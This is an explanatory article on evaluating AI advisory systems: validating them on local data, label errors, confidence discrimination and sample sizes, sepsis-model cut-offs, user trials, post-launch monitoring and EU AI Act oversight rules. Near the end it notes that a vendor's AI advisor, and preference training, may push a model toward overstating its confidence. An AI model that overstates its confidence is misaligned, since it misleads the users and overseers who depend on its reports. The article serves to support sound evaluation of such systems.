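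Results from one hospital may not carry over to another. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals that had more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of sepsis models for intensive care, found that fewer than half of the studies included an external validation, which tests a model on data from elsewhere.

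A firm testing a chatbot can follow the same principle by using consecutive questions that its staff or customers have asked, including the awkward ones. It should keep the whole set from the developer so that the questions don't end up in training data.

### Check the labels

Errors in the answer key do the most damage when the advisor is very accurate. Suppose the key wrongly fails 5% of right answers, regardless of the advisor's confidence. Of C's 80 right answers, 4 join the 20 real mistakes. Confidence can't separate those 4 from the other right answers, so the measured type 2 AUC becomes

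(20 × 0.78 + 4 × 0.5) / 24 = 0.73

If an advisor with the same AUC of 0.78 is right on 980 of 1,000 cases, the key marks 49 of those right answers as wrong, in addition to the 20 real mistakes, and the measured AUC drops to 0.58. A key that marks only 1% of right answers as wrong would still lower it to 0.69. Cacioli's faulty automatic marker shows that such errors also happen in published research.

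A second expert should therefore check every apparent mistake and a random sample of the apparent successes, since some of those may be mistakes too. Checking every apparent mistake is practical because there are few of them. The experts should judge the cases without seeing the advisor's answers. Collins and colleagues ask researchers to report any such blinding, who judged the outcomes, and why they defined the outcomes as they did.

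### Mistakes are the scarce resource

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for how much an area varies by chance from one sample to another. For an area A measured on R right and W wrong answers, the standard error is the square root of

[A(1 − A) + (R − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (W − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (R × W)

Q₁ is the chance that two random right answers both have higher confidence than a random wrong one. Q₂ is the chance that one random right answer has higher confidence than both of two random wrong ones. A common shortcut, which assumes exponential distributions, sets Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). This gives a standard error of 0.05 for C. The table shows how more cases would change the standard error for an area of 0.78.

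| Right answers | Wrong answers | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 0.050 | 0.68 to 0.88 |
| 800 | 20 | 0.041 | 0.70 to 0.86 |
| 80 | 200 | 0.033 | 0.72 to 0.84 |
| 800 | 200 | 0.016 | 0.75 to 0.81 |

Adding 180 wrong answers to a test narrows the confidence interval for the advisor's discrimination more than adding 720 right ones. An advisor that is right 98% of the time needs about 1,000 cases to produce 20 mistakes, and the interval would still run from 0.70 to 0.86.

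*Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommends testing a clinical model on at least 100 patients who have the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. If the same rule holds for a type 2 test, where the rare outcome is a mistake, the 98% accurate advisor would need 5,000 to 10,000 cases to produce that many mistakes.

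Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, treat such rules as only a starting point, because precision also depends on how the predictions are spread. They simulated 100 tests of a Covid-19 model that was perfectly calibrated by design. Each test had 100 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the estimated share who deteriorated ranged from about 60% to 100% across the tests. A hospital that ran only one of these tests could easily have adjusted a model that was already well calibrated.

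Testers can find mistakes faster by choosing harder cases, but the accuracy and AUC will then describe those cases instead of the buyer's. A narrower question is often more useful. If a hospital will act only on C's 95% label, it mainly needs to know how accurate that label is. C was right in 57 of 60 such cases, which gives a 95% interval of about 86% to 98%. To show that the label is at least 90% accurate, the hospital would need about 140 such cases with no more than seven mistakes.

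### Report results at the cut-off, and for each group

The buyer's report should give the advisor's accuracy, its type 2 AUC, a calibration curve and the results at the chosen cut-off, each with a confidence interval. TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist for reporting studies of prediction models, also includes confidence intervals, along with results for important subgroups and a justification of the sample size. It does not set a minimum standard for a model's performance.

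Dividing a test into subgroups can leave very few mistakes in each. C made only three of its 20 mistakes on geography. With 57 right answers and three wrong ones, an area of 0.78 would have an interval of about 0.57 to 0.99. A test that finds no difference between groups may have too few mistakes to reveal one, so a buyer who cares about a particular group needs to collect extra cases from it.

Epic's second sepsis model shows why measuring performance at the cut-off requires local data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. This time the ROC areas were close to or above Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. For each health system, the researchers found the cut-off score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

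| Health system | ROC area | Score needed | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A score of 14 in Michigan was equivalent to a score of 37 at Emory, even though every health system had adjusted the sepsis model to its own past patients. If Michigan used Emory's cut-off, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. MetroHealth had the best discrimination, but four in five of its alerts were still false because sepsis was rare there.

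These figures also leave some patients out. The model can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the study excluded people who developed sepsis before then. In Michigan they made up 30% of sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of the total.

An advisory system's measured accuracy also depends on whether alerts are counted by visit or by individual score. At Michigan, 13% of alerts were right when counted by visit, but only about one in 69 preceded sepsis within four hours when counted by score. The per-visit figure suits a hospital that wants a watchlist, and the per-score figure suits one that will call a nurse to the bedside for every alert.

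### Test the advisor with its users

Sieck and Arkes describe an earlier formula for predicting acute heart disease that distinguished well between patients with and without the disease, and whose probabilities closely matched the observed rates. Its developers had tested it in an emergency room, and when doctors there could choose whether to use it, they did so for 2.8% of patients.

Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, had students predict whether potential jurors favoured physician-assisted suicide. The students could consult an equation that was right 77% of the time. They seldom did, and they were highly overconfident and performed worse than the equation. Telling them the right answer after each case did not reduce their overconfidence. More intensive feedback on their calibration did, and the students who received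 it also consulted the equation more and made better judgements. Training may therefore need to show users how well they do alone, as well as how well the advisor does.

Confidence displays need their own test. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and advice from a scripted "AI" that was right half the time. On eight puzzles, the AI expressed high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one, and seeing the advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points. On seven others, it expressed high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. Fregosi and colleagues call this a difference in calibration, but it is equally a difference in discrimination. Everyone saw the same advice on the same puzzles, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of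 the gap.

A buyer can run a similar trial by randomly assigning staff to work alone, with the advisor's recommendations only, or with its recommendations and confidence. If a second reader is available, a fourth group could use the tie-breaking method. The buyer should compare the groups' net benefit, then use the cases where staff and advisor disagreed to calculate the staff's d' and c. A low d' means staff need better information about individual cases. If d' is adequate but c is in the wrong place, telling staff how often the advisor is right may be enough.

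An advisor that is right 95% of the time gives only about two wrong recommendations in 40 cases, so the trial will need extra cases in which the advisor is known to be wrong. The buyer then has to reweight the results to match the advisor's real error rate. Staff who see unusually many mistakes may become more cautious than they would be at work, so the extra cases should be few and spread over many people.

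### Match the remedy to the finding

If confidence discriminates well but the percentages are wrong, the buyer can correct them using past results. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* (2026) notes that models with high discrimination can be poorly calibrated in new settings, so buyers will often find this problem. The buyer should check the corrected percentages on cases that were not used to set them.

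Good discrimination also lets the advisor abstain when it is unsure. If C abstained on its 40 weaker cases, the people who received them would need to have time for the work and get more than 57.5% right for abstaining to help, so the test should include those people.

If the type 2 AUC is close to 0.5, the buyer should withhold case-by-case confidence and tell users the advisor's overall accuracy, separately for each subject they can recognize. Fregosi's results support this. On the five puzzles where the AI always claimed moderate confidence, its advice still improved people's accuracy, whereas misleading confidence removed most of the benefit. Even without case-by-case confidence, an advisor like A can help people who are less accurate than it is when they work alone.

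### Keep testing after launch

Patients, questions and software all change, so a good test result becomes out of date. Suppose an advisor answers 100 cases a month above its cut-off and is right on 95% of them. The buyer might investigate after any month with ten or more mistakes. If accuracy stayed at 95%, chance alone would trigger an investigation about once every three years. If accuracy fell to 90%, the buyer would detect the drop within one month 55% of the time and within two months 80% of the time. Detecting it would take much longer if only 20 cases were checked each month.

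Other warning signs, such as a change in the kinds of cases or in how often the advisor claims high confidence, can be detected without knowing the right answers. These signs are good reasons to test again, but an advisor can get worse without becoming less confident. A software update should also trigger a new test.

Advice can contaminate the records that a hospital uses to check it. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to do both can help create the evidence that it was right. The four health systems saw no significant change in sepsis rates after they started using the new model, which makes a large effect less likely. A hospital can guard against this problem by having experts who don't know about the alerts review a random sample of records.

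Someone also needs the authority to act on the results. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish staff who correct single outputs from those who watch performance over many cases and can have the system retrained. A radiologist who fixes one report at a time may never notice that the same error is becoming more common.

### Advisors who gain by sounding sure

An advisor may have reasons to overstate its confidence. Van Zant (2021), in *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*, had 216 people predict whether stocks would be above a certain price. Some made their predictions privately. Others acted as advisors and earned a lottery ticket each time a computer-simulated client bought their prediction. After the first round, greater confidence reduced an advisor's chance of being hired if the prediction had been wrong, and had no effect if it had been right.

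Participants were 81% confident on average but right only 53% of the time. The advisors were more overconfident than the private group through all ten rounds, despite the penalty. After a mistake, the private group became less overconfident and the advisors didn't, although the difference between the groups' reactions was not statistically clear. The private group earned its lottery entry just for finishing, so the comparison can't separate the effect of having an audience from the effect of being rewarded for winning clients. Either way, a buyer can't assume that losing business will make an advisor less overconfident.

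A company that sells an AI advisor has a similar motive, and training on people's preferences may also push the model towards sounding sure. The buyer can therefore choose the test cases and score the answers itself. It could also tie part of the fee to a score like Damani and colleagues' training reward, which rewards both correct answers and well-calibrated confidence.

### What European law requires

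The European Union's AI Act sets rules for high-risk uses of AI, including hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Most of these rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. Providers must state accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions, but the article does not specify which metrics to use. A provider could report 80% accuracy for each of A, B, C and D without revealing how their confidence differs.

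Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check this. An auditor can use a checklist, which might ask whether staff have been trained and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers can observe whether overseers catch errors, which is more convincing but takes time and expertise.

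The sceptical instruction in Peters and Scharlau's experiments did not clearly reduce people's reliance on wrong advice, yet it would probably satisfy a checklist item on automation bias. A trial with known errors would measure the overseers' d' and criterion, which the checklist leaves out. The trial would also need a pass mark, which depends on how much harm a missed error does in that use. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without concrete standards, almost any form of oversight could count as compliant. Standards bodies were still working on the details when their paper was written.
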